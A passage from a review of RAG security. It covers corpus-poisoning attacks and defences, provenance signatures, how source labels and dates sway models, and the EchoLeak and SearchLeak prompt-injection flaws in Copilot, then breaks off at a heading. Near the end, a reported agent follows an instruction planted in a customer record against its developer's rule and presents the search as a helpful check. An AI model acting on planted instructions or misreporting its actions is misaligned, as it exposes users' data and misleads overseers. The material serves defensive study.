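The defence blocked most attacks, but with Llama it reduced accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points when there was no attack. It also needs most of the retrieved passages to be genuine. With Mistral-7B, the attack's success rate stayed below 14% for up to two planted passages in ten, but with four or more, the attacker's answer could become more common than the correct one.

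Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the internal state that an attacker cannot erase by rewording the text. But their mathematical guarantee assumes that the planted passages are already well separated from the honest ones, and they note that this will not be true of every false document. The method measures how far a passage departs from the majority, not whether it is false. The outlier can therefore be the correct passage, as when a corpus holds four copies of the 2023 travel policy and only one of the current 2026 policy.

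### Filters that recognise the test attack

A filter can do well in an experiment because it detects an incidental feature of the attack. For example, PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. It leaves the question out and mixes false statements with harmless text, so that the planted documents no longer cluster. The table compares attack success rates on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B and ten planted documents per question.

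| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing passages that contain the question | 7.6% | 75.2% |
| TrustRAG | 8.2% | 29.1% |
| RobustRAG | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| Reranking | 61.7% | 61.8% |

CamoDocs was weaker on the other collections, succeeding against TrustRAG for 9.1% of the Natural Questions questions and 15.6% of the MS MARCO questions. RobustRAG did poorly against both attacks on HotpotQA because ten planted documents per question violated its assumption that most retrieved documents are legitimate.

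Kumar and Sahaym reached a similar conclusion with a simpler test. They deleted only the question from PoisonedRAG's own passages for Natural Questions, and the retriever still fetched 93% of the passages. They then applied their own version of RAGuard, a filter from Cheng, Sun and colleagues' *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025). RAGuard flags passages that match the question unusually closely or contain text that a language model predicts poorly. Their version missed 19.1% of the planted passages before the deletion and 76.3% after it.

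The study is small, with 40 evaluation questions for each corpus of 21,000 to 34,000 documents. Kumar and Sahaym rewrote most of the defences themselves and corrected an error in one of them after an earlier draft. They also generated most of the planted text from published templates. Their exact rates therefore need confirmation on larger collections. The deletion test is more convincing because it uses the original attackers' text and agrees with the CamoDocs results.

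### The cost of removing good documents

Jung and colleagues also measured what TrustRAG does when nobody attacks. Again using Llama-3.1-8B, they compared results on HotpotQA with results on NeoQA, a question set about invented facts that no model could have learned in training.

| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched documents that TrustRAG removed | 91.48% | 12.78% |
| Accuracy without a defence | 29.13% | 49.10% |
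| Accuracy with TrustRAG | 5.79% | 43.70% |
| Accuracy with no documents at all | 3.28% | 37.20% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed so much that the model did little better than it would have with an empty corpus. Accuracy stayed between 4.32% and 12.62% at every clustering threshold tried. The loss was much smaller on HotpotQA, partly because the model could answer many questions from training. As with NeoQA, a model can't rely on training to answer questions about a company's private documents, so tests on public collections probably understate the loss of accuracy on private ones. The share of documents removed also varies with the corpus. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's clustering stage removed about 1% of the good passages from a medical corpus and 67% from a financial one.

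Voting has a different drawback. Many HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more passages, and a model that reads each passage separately may never process those facts together. Without an attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 71–76% to 55–57% across the three models that Quan and colleagues tested. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case, in which a strict, simplified version of RobustRAG cut the attack's success rate to 1% but left only 5% of answers correct. A system can achieve a low attack success rate by answering almost nothing, so the rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it. Voting is also slow, with RobustRAG taking 3.15 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 0.49 without a defence.

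Agreement among legitimate documents also causes errors. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean corpus, GuardRAG wrongly flagged them as a coordinated attack. It removed an average of 3.56 passages per question, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. An organisation that explains the same rule on several pages creates the same pattern.

#### Five bad documents in a million

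Even a low rate of false alarms can make a filter unworkable when planted documents are rare. Suppose an operator filters a corpus of a million documents, five of which are planted, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Even if it catches all five planted documents, it also flags about 50,000 good ones, so only about one flagged document in 10,000 is planted. Checking them all at two minutes each would take more than 1,600 hours, and deleting them unchecked would remove about 5% of the corpus.

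The numbers are smaller if the filter checks only fetched passages, as most of these defences do. With ten good passages per question and independent errors, a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate removes at least one good passage for about 40% of questions. Losing one may do little harm if several passages contain the answer, but a document such as the current travel policy may be the only correct source.

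Such false-alarm rates are realistic. Cheng and colleagues set RAGuard's thresholds so that each of its tests flags a fixed share of ordinary text, 2.5% in their example. Together the tests can flag up to 10%. Kumar and Sahaym measured 9.8% in their version. They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold the defence would use in practice. An operator could not estimate from those results how much ordinary text the defences would wrongly flag.

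### Tracing a wrong answer to its document

An operator can start from a reported wrong answer instead of screening every document in advance. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAGForensics, which repeats the search for the affected question. It identifies which of the top passages caused the wrong answer, sets them aside and fetches the next ones. It stops when none of the top passages looks poisoned, so it never has to examine the rest of the corpus.

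RAGForensics can be used only once the wrong answer is known. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which is meant to work without that knowledge and runs before the model answers. TRACE finds the words in each passage that most influence the model and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several passages. At a sensitive setting, it detected 95–100% of PoisonedRAG attacks on three models, while Chen and colleagues' version of RAGForensics detected 85–99%. At a more balanced setting, TRACE raised false alarms for 13.16% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 39.22% when at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, though this figure is imprecise because only 17 questions were in that group. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE cannot distinguish agreement among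 genuine passages from agreement among planted ones.

A planted claim may also be one sentence in an otherwise useful passage. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traced errors to the exact stretch of text by asking the question again with parts of the passages hidden. If hiding a sentence makes the wrong answer disappear, that sentence probably caused it. The operator can then repair the passage without losing the correct text around it.

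Cui and Liu's method works only if the system logged each answer with the passages used to produce it, including their boundaries and the exact text given to the model. To remove the text, the operator also needs write access to the corpus and must be able to rebuild the index. In an organisation, the operator must correct the source document as well as the index, or the next update will restore the error. On the open web, the operator cannot correct the page and can only exclude it from its own system.

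Tracing also depends on someone noticing an error, and an employee who has never seen the right hotel limit may not notice a plausible wrong one. The search finds only documents that affect the reported question, so text that the same attacker planted for other questions stays in place. Tracing also doesn't show why the text that caused the answer was there. It would identify the colleague's mistaken summary, the 2023 policy or the outside email as the cause of a wrong amount, but each needs a different remedy.

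### Authorised and planted corrections

Suppose the finance department raises the hotel limit from €180 to €200 and publishes a short notice: "The limit has changed. Earlier documents are no longer valid." An attacker then gets a copy of the notice into the corpus, identical except that it gives the new limit as €260.

None of the methods above gives a sound basis for accepting one notice and rejecting the other. In a vote, the older documents outnumber both notices. The notices contradict the older documents in the same way, so both are likely to be outliers in a model's internal state. The model's training data contains nothing about the new limit. Clustering ignores a single notice, but if staff copy the genuine one to several pages, it may form the kind of tight group that the filter removes.

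Bin Munir and colleagues designed their defence, TRIS, to preserve genuine changes. A language model compares each document with what it learned in training and drops any that strongly contradict this, unless there is evidence of a legitimate update. TRIS also keeps documents when the model's judgement is uncertain. However, if the evidence of an update is in the document's own text, an attacker can write it too. CorruptRAG, described in the previous section, already presents its false answer as the latest information. Kumar and Sahaym note that attacks phrased as corrections look like legitimate updates, and they did not test whether any filter can distinguish them.

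Readers can still spot some false corrections from their content. A notice that sets the hotel limit at €18,000 is implausible whoever wrote it. If a notice cites a decision by the finance director, a reader can check that claim, but would need the finance department's records to do so.

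## Experiments on whether a document's source and date reach the model and change its answer

A digital signature could distinguish the finance department's notice of a €200 hotel limit from the attacker's notice of €260. If the department signs its notice, software can confirm that the department issued it, and the attacker cannot make a valid signature for the forged one. The signature improves the assistant's answer only if software checks it and then either drops the forged notice or labels the genuine one for the model, and a label helps only if the model takes account of it.

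### What hashes, signatures and content credentials can show

A hash is a short code that software computes from the bytes of a file. The common method SHA-256 always produces a 256-bit code, and changing one character of the file produces a different code. An operator who saves a policy's hash can compute it again later, and a match shows that the file has not changed. The hash does not identify the author, and it does not protect against someone who can replace both the file and the saved hash.

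A digital signature shows who vouched for the file. The signer computes it from the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The reader still needs evidence that the key belongs to the finance department, usually a certificate from an organisation both sides trust.

Content credentials attach a signed history to a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard for them. A credential can record where a photograph came from, how someone edited it and which tools they used.

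*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that operators trace data to its origin, log its path through an AI system, and use hashes to detect changes in storage and transmission. It also recommends that anyone who revises signed data sign the revision. The agencies wrote the advice on signatures mainly for training data, but it matters at least as much for a retrieval corpus, where documents keep changing.

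None of these tools shows that a statement is true. The agencies give that warning about content credentials. In *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from a group led by the Library of Congress, Murray and Sternfeld (2026) likewise leave it to researchers and subject experts to judge whether a source is truthful.

A signature also doesn't show that a rule is still in force, so someone has to record separately when a new document replaces an old one. *TrustChain-RAG* (Dzialo, 2026) describes a system for regulated companies that keeps such a record. When a document enters the corpus, the software computes one hash over its text, author, date, classification and access permissions. A later update adds a "supersedes" link, and the search skips documents that staff have retracted.

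Dzialo's chain of trust starts when a document enters the system, so it exposes only later tampering. A document that was already false still gets a valid hash, though the log identifies the account that added it. Three departments each keep a copy of the log on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which every entry depends on the ones before it. Dzialo concedes that the distributed trust is "theatrical" if one administrator controls all three copies.

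### What survives when software cuts a signed document

A policy's hash and signature do not match a passage cut from it. An operator can restore the link by checking the signature first, then cutting the document *d* into passages *p*₁ to *pₙ*, and signing a list of hashes:

*H*(*d*), *H*(*p*₁), *H*(*p*₂), …, *H*(*pₙ*)

When the retriever returns a passage, software computes its hash and looks for it in the list. A match shows which file the passage came from and that nobody has altered the passage since the operator cut it from the file, but not which conditions or exceptions the cut left out. The operator, not the finance department, signs the list, so a reader has to trust the operator to have cut the document fairly. The NSA similarly advises operators who crop or resize an image to store the result as a new entry and document the change.

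Software has to perform these checks because a language model does not do any of them by reading a passage. The software then has to exclude the passage or label it, for example as "Finance department, in force since 1 January 2026".

### How models respond to a stated source or date

In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models a disputed question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and one web passage arguing for each side. They counted how often the model's answer agreed with each passage. Adding a line that stated which question the text was about made the model agree with a passage considerably more often. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone made little difference or slightly reduced agreement. The models did not see web addresses or publication dates, so the experiment shows only that they relied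 heavily on relevance, which the retriever has already selected for.

*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) varied documents' authorship labels. Models were more likely to cite documents labeled as human-written, even when a language model had written them.

#### Invented dates

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages for each question, then rank them again with an invented publication date in front of each passage, from 1926 for the best-ranked to 2025 for the worst. The average date of the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the question set, and one passage moved 95 places. In a second test with pairs of equally relevant passages, giving the less favoured one a newer date reversed up to 25% of the choices.

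These effects are smaller than they may sound. A model that followed only the dates would have made the top ten 90 years newer. The top ten also started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made them newer, and some of the shift may be ordinary instability in the rankings. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024. Still, the result fits the success of CorruptRAG, the attack that presents a false answer as the latest information.

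#### Invented sources

The most careful test of source labels is by Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and products, with the two tables in each pair differing in one fact. Because the facts were invented, the models could not fall back on their training. Schuster and colleagues measured how much a source label changed the probability of an answer:

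preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

If a model gives €180 a probability of 50% without labels and 70% when the label names the finance department, the preference is 20 percentage points.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. When both tables had sources, the overall ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social-media users last. That order is a sensible default, but Schuster and colleagues point out that no ranking suits every subject, because interest groups can capture institutions and an individual may know more than an institution does.

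Repetition overturned the ranking. The researchers set one government table against a claim from social media and varied how the claim appeared.

| Social-media claim | Average change in preference | Source that models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points | social media |
| the same table twice from one account | 30.0 points | social media |
| one table that names both accounts | 6.2 points | government |

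The second copy of the text had a large effect, and the second account added little. A wrong hotel limit copied onto several wiki pages can therefore outweigh an official label, much as it can change the result of a vote among passages. Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it did not fully restore the original ranking. Further training of one small model, combined with an instruction about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

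The models were all open-weight, from 2024 and 2025, and chose between two fixed answers without reasoning first. A current assistant that reasons before it answers may behave differently.

### Forged authority

If models respond to labels, an attacker has a reason to write them. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note of the form "According to the verified source, the answer is X", where X was wrong. The note gave no evidence and no source had been verified, but it changed 45–88% of previously correct answers to X in every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording on five models. A hedged suggestion had the least effect and "verified source" had the most.

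The models already knew the answers, whereas they would not know a company's private rules. Kumar and Chopra placed the note inside a block formatted as a retrieved document, but they did not run a live retrieval system.

The same wrong answer usually had less effect when a user who claimed to be an expert put it forward. To find out why, Kumar and Chopra looked at the models' internal states. They averaged the change that a source's endorsement produces in the state, which gives a direction *v* of length one, and then removed that direction from the state *h* while the model was answering:

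*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

On trivia, this reduced agreement with the wrong source from 43% to 5% in Qwen3.5 and from 83% to 64% in OLMo 3.1, but hardly changed it in Gemma 4. Removing the direction for a user's endorsement mostly left agreement with the source unchanged. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore do little to protect it from false labels in documents. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models could still benefit from a correct source, so the intervention is not yet a practical defence.

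More impressive labels also had more effect in other experiments. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that titles such as "Chief Medical Officer" and "senior judge" were the most effective at changing models' answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a false claim more often when its source was described as more accurate in the past. The models had no evidence of this track record beyond the sentence asserting it, though relying on it would be reasonable if it were real.

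Source labels do not always change a model's answer. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) labelled proposed answers as coming from either the model itself or another assistant. Models rated answers labelled as their own about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, but corrected every wrong answer under both labels. Neither label described the source as an authority, which may explain why the results differ from Kumar and Chopra's.

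#### Warning labels

Marking doubtful documents may not protect users from errors in them. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested this on Claude Opus 5 with an artificial task in which the model had to give an item's colour code or abstain. When a lookup record contained a wrong code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials, compared with 15 of 24 when the record also had extra fields marking it "unchecked". The extra fields lowered the model's use of correct records from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12.

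The study is small, and the marked record differed from the plain one in ten fields and in their order, so it does not isolate the effect of the word "unchecked". The rate for plain records also fell to 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated that part four days later. The result was clearer in a separate run where the model could look up the item with an independent checking tool. It did so in all 144 trials and answered every one correctly. Giving a model access to the authoritative version may therefore help more than warning it about other versions.

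### An old version beside the new one

Even without forged documents, a corpus can mislead a model if it contains a genuine document that is out of date. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test from facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. They told the models the current date, showed when each document was last modified, and instructed them to prefer the most recent information. The table compares results when the models received one current passage and two irrelevant ones with results when an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones.

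| Model | Correct, no old version | Correct, old version present | Wrong, no old version | Wrong, old version present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

In the remaining cases the model responded that it did not know. One outdated passage therefore lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points, even though the prompt also contained the right answer, the dates and the instruction.

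The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but differently for each model. The larger Llama model's accuracy rose to 88% with the newest passages first and fell to 74% with the oldest first, while Qwen's fell to 41% with the newest first and rose to 64% with the oldest first. If an operator tunes the order for one model and then switches to another, that order could reduce accuracy.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell which passage was current. When the larger Llama model classified both passages correctly, it answered 93% of the questions correctly. When it recognised the old passage as outdated but not the new one as current, it answered 36% of the questions incorrectly.

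All three models are from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. The old and new passages were versions of the same article, so they were unusually alike, which Ouyang and colleagues list as a limitation. This limitation matters less for an organisation's policies, because successive versions of a policy are just as alike. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) includes questions about company documents where a newer document invalidates facts in an older one.

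Deleting old versions creates the opposite problem. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) tested a system on questions about French tax law as it stood on earlier dates. One article, on tax-exempt income, has had 94 versions. With only the current text in the corpus, the system gave both the right article and the exact value for 2.7% of the questions, no better than the model did without documents. It could hardly have done better without the applicable versions, but the articles it cited were real and looked convincing.

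A system can also present a rule as current before it takes effect. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) includes a small test on building regulations, run 18 days before some amendments took effect. In each of the two indexes that contained the amendments, the system presented a future rule as current in one of five cases. It answered correctly when asked outright whether a provision was in force, so the date was available to it, but it did not apply the date when the question was about something else.

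### Noticing a conflict and telling the user

Search results often contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues' finding that this happened for 25% of unambiguous general-knowledge questions. A good answer depends on why the documents disagree. The user needs the newer figure if one document is out of date, but should be told about the disagreement if experts are divided.

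In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with their Google search results, and human experts labelled the kind of conflict in each set of results. The models saw every result with its web address and, where available, its date. When a question had a single correct answer, the models' responses contained it in 87–92% of cases. But only 59–68% of responses handled the conflict as the experts thought they should. For instance, some presented an old figure as a rival opinion, and others presented one side of a dispute as settled. The models correctly named the kind of conflict 53–65% of the time when asked.

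When Cattan and colleagues told models the correct kind of conflict, 88–91% of responses were appropriate. The best model's share of appropriate responses rose from 36% to 88% on conflicting opinions but only from 74% to 80% on outdated or false information. The second group has just 67 questions, so its gain is about four questions. It is still plausible that knowing some results are out of date helps less, because the model must then work out which ones.

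A model that doesn't mention a conflict may still be able to detect it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) instructed models to adopt two incompatible personas. The models raised the conflict in some form in 96% of responses when asked directly whether the personas were compatible, but in 50% when carrying out ordinary tasks. The conflict was between instructions rather than documents, but the building-regulations test found a similar gap between direct and ordinary questions. A user who asks only for the hotel limit may not learn that the documents give four different limits.

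Operators can look for conflicts in the corpus before users ask questions. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes comparing each new passage with similar ones already in the corpus at upload, and asking the uploader to resolve any contradiction. Each conflict is then handled once instead of at every question. But the uploader may not have the authority that condition 5 requires for that decision.

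### Weighting retrieval by trust in the source

Instead of leaving the judgement to the model, an operator can multiply each similarity score by a weight *w* for the document's source:

*s′*(*q*, *d*) = *w*(*d*) × *s*(*q*, *d*)

There is little evidence on how well this works. Dzialo's system has a component called trust-aware retrieval, but it filters documents by what the user is allowed to see, not by how trustworthy the source is. The closest measured case is Ouyang and colleagues' search engine, which can weight documents by age. Without the weight, it put a current document in the top five for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. With the weight, these rates fell to 70% and 50%, so it removed many outdated documents but also some current ones.

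The travel-expenses example shows what a trust weight could and could not do. Suppose the operator gives the finance department a weight of 1, the staff wiki 0.8 and outside mail 0.3. The last column shows what happens if software instead identifies each document's source from its text, and the email claims to be from the finance department.

| Passage | Similarity | Weighted by actual source | Weighted by claimed source |
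|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's summary, €210 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Outside email, €260 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 2023 policy, €150 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2026 policy, €180 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Weighting by the actual source moves the email to last place and the summary to third. It cannot separate the two policies, because the same department wrote both, so the superseded one comes first. Telling them apart requires a record of which version is in force. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) stresses that the system must check this record when it reads a document, because marking a document invalid does not by itself keep it out of the results.

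Weighting documents by the source given in their text puts the email first. This could happen in practice. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* describes a published method, ConflictRAG, that ranks sources by signs of authority and recency taken from the text itself. If the operator's software instead sets the weight by the mailbox or folder a document came through, the email keeps its weight of 0.3 whatever source its text gives.

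## Indirect prompt injection found in deployed assistants

The outside email in the travel-expenses example contains a false hotel limit and an instruction for AI assistants to recommend a particular agency. A trust weight of 0.3 makes the retriever less likely to return the email. If the retriever still returns it, the model receives the whole text and may follow the instruction.

### Why a model can take a document's text for a command

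The formula for a RAG answer, *y* = *F*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *D*), *P*), shows separate inputs, but software joins them into one text before the model reads them:

*x* = *P* + *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ + *q*

The model receives the developer's instructions, the retrieved passages and the question joined into one text. Because developers train models to carry out requests, a request in a retrieved passage can influence the answer just as one in the instructions or the question does.

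Databases once had a similar weakness to an attack called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a field on a website and the database runs it. David C explains that programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the programmer's command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can put markers around retrieved passages and train the model to prioritise *P*. But the markers are only more text in *x*, and training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a passage without ruling it out.

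### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Microsoft's office software, answers employees' questions using their mailbox, their chat history and the company files they can open. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security company's research group, privately reported to Microsoft that a single email from outside could make Copilot disclose internal data. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak.

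*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot. An attacker could email instructions for the model to an employee, who did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question for which the email seemed relevant, Copilot fetched it, the model followed the instructions, and sensitive information could reach a server that the attacker controlled. Getting the data out also depended on more ordinary weaknesses in how Microsoft's software handled Copilot's answers.

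Even in this "zero-click" attack, the email therefore had to meet the retrieval condition before it could work, just as a planted false passage must. Aim Labs got Copilot to fetch its email in response to questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no figure for how often this happened.

The attacker could have obtained anything in the model's input, including the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had fetched and the names of the user and the organisation. The attack could reach company files only when Copilot fetched them, as it would have done when an employee asked about a planned acquisition. The attacker could also keep the email out of the sources that Copilot cited, so a user who opened them would have found only genuine company documents.

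*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft began repairs in the spring, completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, and published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in an international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Customers did not need to install anything. According to Ravia, they could not have protected themselves earlier, because Aim Labs knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack.

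Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. The software developer Simon Willison disagrees in a blog post, describing EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those attacks also made a model put private data into a link, but the data leaked only when the user clicked it. EchoLeak was new in that it didn't require the click.

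#### The design fault

Microsoft had a filter meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. It missed this email because the instructions read like an ordinary request to the email's recipient. Ravia adds that developers have few good examples of real injections for training such filters.

Ravia considers the main fault to be what the model could do after reading the email. He calls it an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot had the employee's access to internal documents while it processed the sender's text, so the sender, who was not allowed to read those documents, could use that access. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" because nobody can reliably prevent the confusion.

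Ravia argues that scope violations deserve their own category because describing a flaw more precisely helps engineers find more precise defences. He compares them with stack overflows, memory errors for which engineers developed a specific safeguard after distinguishing them from related errors. His team has developed software to protect against scope violations, so it has a commercial interest in the new category. The distinction between instructions that spoil an answer and instructions that reach other people's data is still useful.

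### An authentic but hostile document

The email could be fully authentic by the archival definition. The attacker could write from any address, so the message could carry its true sender and date. Nobody had to alter it after it arrived, and the organisation held it in its own mail system. A digital signature would have confirmed all this without making the email any safer, and preserving the email faithfully would have preserved the attacker's instructions too.

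Checking its facts would not have helped much either. The documents in the poisoning experiments made false statements, but a hostile email can consist entirely of requests, which a reviewer cannot check for truth.

The attack could therefore work even if several trust conditions held. Each passage could carry the sender's name and the date (condition 1), the mail server could log the message's arrival and any later change (part of condition 2), and the passages could match the email word for word (condition 6). The attack did require conditions 3 and 9 to fail. Condition 3 is that outsiders cannot add text to the corpus, but a mailbox is meant to receive text from outsiders. An operator that wants the assistant to search incoming mail therefore has to rely mainly on condition 9, which is that the system never obeys fetched text.

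Custody also has a different effect here than in a paper archive, where filing a stranger's letter gives the stranger no access to the other files. When Copilot fetched a stranger's email, it placed the text beside internal records in the model's input and gave it the same status, and the model could act on it.

The email's provenance was still useful because it showed that the text came from outside. Reddy and Gujral recommend using provenance for access control, so that a document's origin determines what the system may do after reading it. This would limit the system's actions even when the document is authentic.

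### SearchLeak

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another way to steal data through Copilot, using its enterprise search function. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the instruction came in a link rather than in a stored document. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so security tools that check links were unlikely to block it. When an employee clicked it, Copilot treated text in the link as the employee's request and searched their data. An attacker could have obtained emails, login codes for other services, meeting details and company files.

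The Next Web reported that Microsoft designated the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical. Microsoft had fixed it before Varonis published its account on 15 June. Varonis stresses that two of the three weaknesses involved were familiar types of web bug, which the attacker could exploit only because Copilot treated the link's text as an instruction.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
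| Where the instruction came from | an email in the user's mailbox | a link |
| What the victim had to do | ask Copilot a question that made it fetch the email | click the link |
| Role of the retrieval corpus | carried the instruction and held the data at risk | held the data at risk |
| Public disclosure | June 2025 | June 2026 |

The instruction in SearchLeak came from a link rather than a document in the corpus, so the attack was not indirect prompt injection in the strict sense. It could have worked even if every document was genuine, current and approved. Condition 9 would not have stopped it either, since that condition covers only fetched text. The search function needed a similar rule for links, such as showing the employee the link's text and waiting for them to submit it.

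### Demonstrated flaws and observed attacks

Researchers demonstrated both flaws on a product that many companies use, which is stronger evidence than a test on a laboratory copy. Neither case is evidence that criminals used the method. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked on a real product.

In the vulnerability record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". CISA recorded this assessment on 14 June 2025, three days after publication. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. For SearchLeak, ThreatCluster's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data* reports that Varonis had no evidence of exploitation when it disclosed the flaw.

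These statements differ in strength because Microsoft ran the service and was best placed to look for signs of an attack, while Varonis could only report that it knew of none. Microsoft also had a reason to reassure customers, however. An employee probably would not have noticed EchoLeak, since Reddy and Gujral note that it might have looked like a broken image in the answer. The two cases therefore show that such attacks were possible, but we can't use them to estimate how often anyone has tried them.

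The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance on agents, which are AI systems that can plan and take actions with little human intervention. It gives the example of a phishing email with instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The guidance presents this as something attackers could do and doesn't cite a case in which it happened.

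### How often current models obey planted instructions

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on prompt injection. It tests its Claude models on a benchmark it developed with the security firm Gray Swan and government AI institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Japanese news service TechFeed, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, in which models write code, use tools or operate graphical interfaces. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's figures from an older Gray Swan benchmark.

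The last column of the table shows what the success rate would be if every attempt had the same chance *p* of success and the attempts were independent:

P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | older | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | older | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
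| Claude Opus 4.8 | newer | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | newer | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because every attempt fails in some situations while others are easy to attack. The two benchmarks use different attacks, so the drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 is partly due to the change of test. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more reliable.

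Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios for agents that use a web browser. Even if those scenarios had been a random sample of what an agent might meet, the result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. They were not a random sample, and an attacker can look for a situation that nobody tested.

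A 0.2% success rate is very low for a single attempt, but an attacker can easily send many emails. If an attacker emailed 1,000 employees and each employee's assistant fetched the message, an average of two attacks would succeed at that rate. This is a rough illustration, because benchmark attacks differ from ordinary emails and a product may have safeguards that the test left out.

The security company Reco describes a failure by another recent model, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent in the sales software Salesforce. The testers planted a fake internal note in a customer record, with an instruction to look up deals with a different company. The developer had instructed the model to treat such fields as data and flag any commands in them, but it ran the search anyway and presented this to the user as a helpful check before drafting a message. A single vendor's example doesn't establish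 a failure rate, but it shows that even a capable model can fail to follow a clear standing instruction.

Comparisons between companies are difficult. VentureBeat reviewed earlier documentation and found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 included some injection results but did not show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its predecessors without publishing absolute success rates. Anthropic's low figures therefore cannot represent the whole industry. An assistant may also run on an older or cheaper model than the ones in the table.

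#### Whether a complete fix is possible

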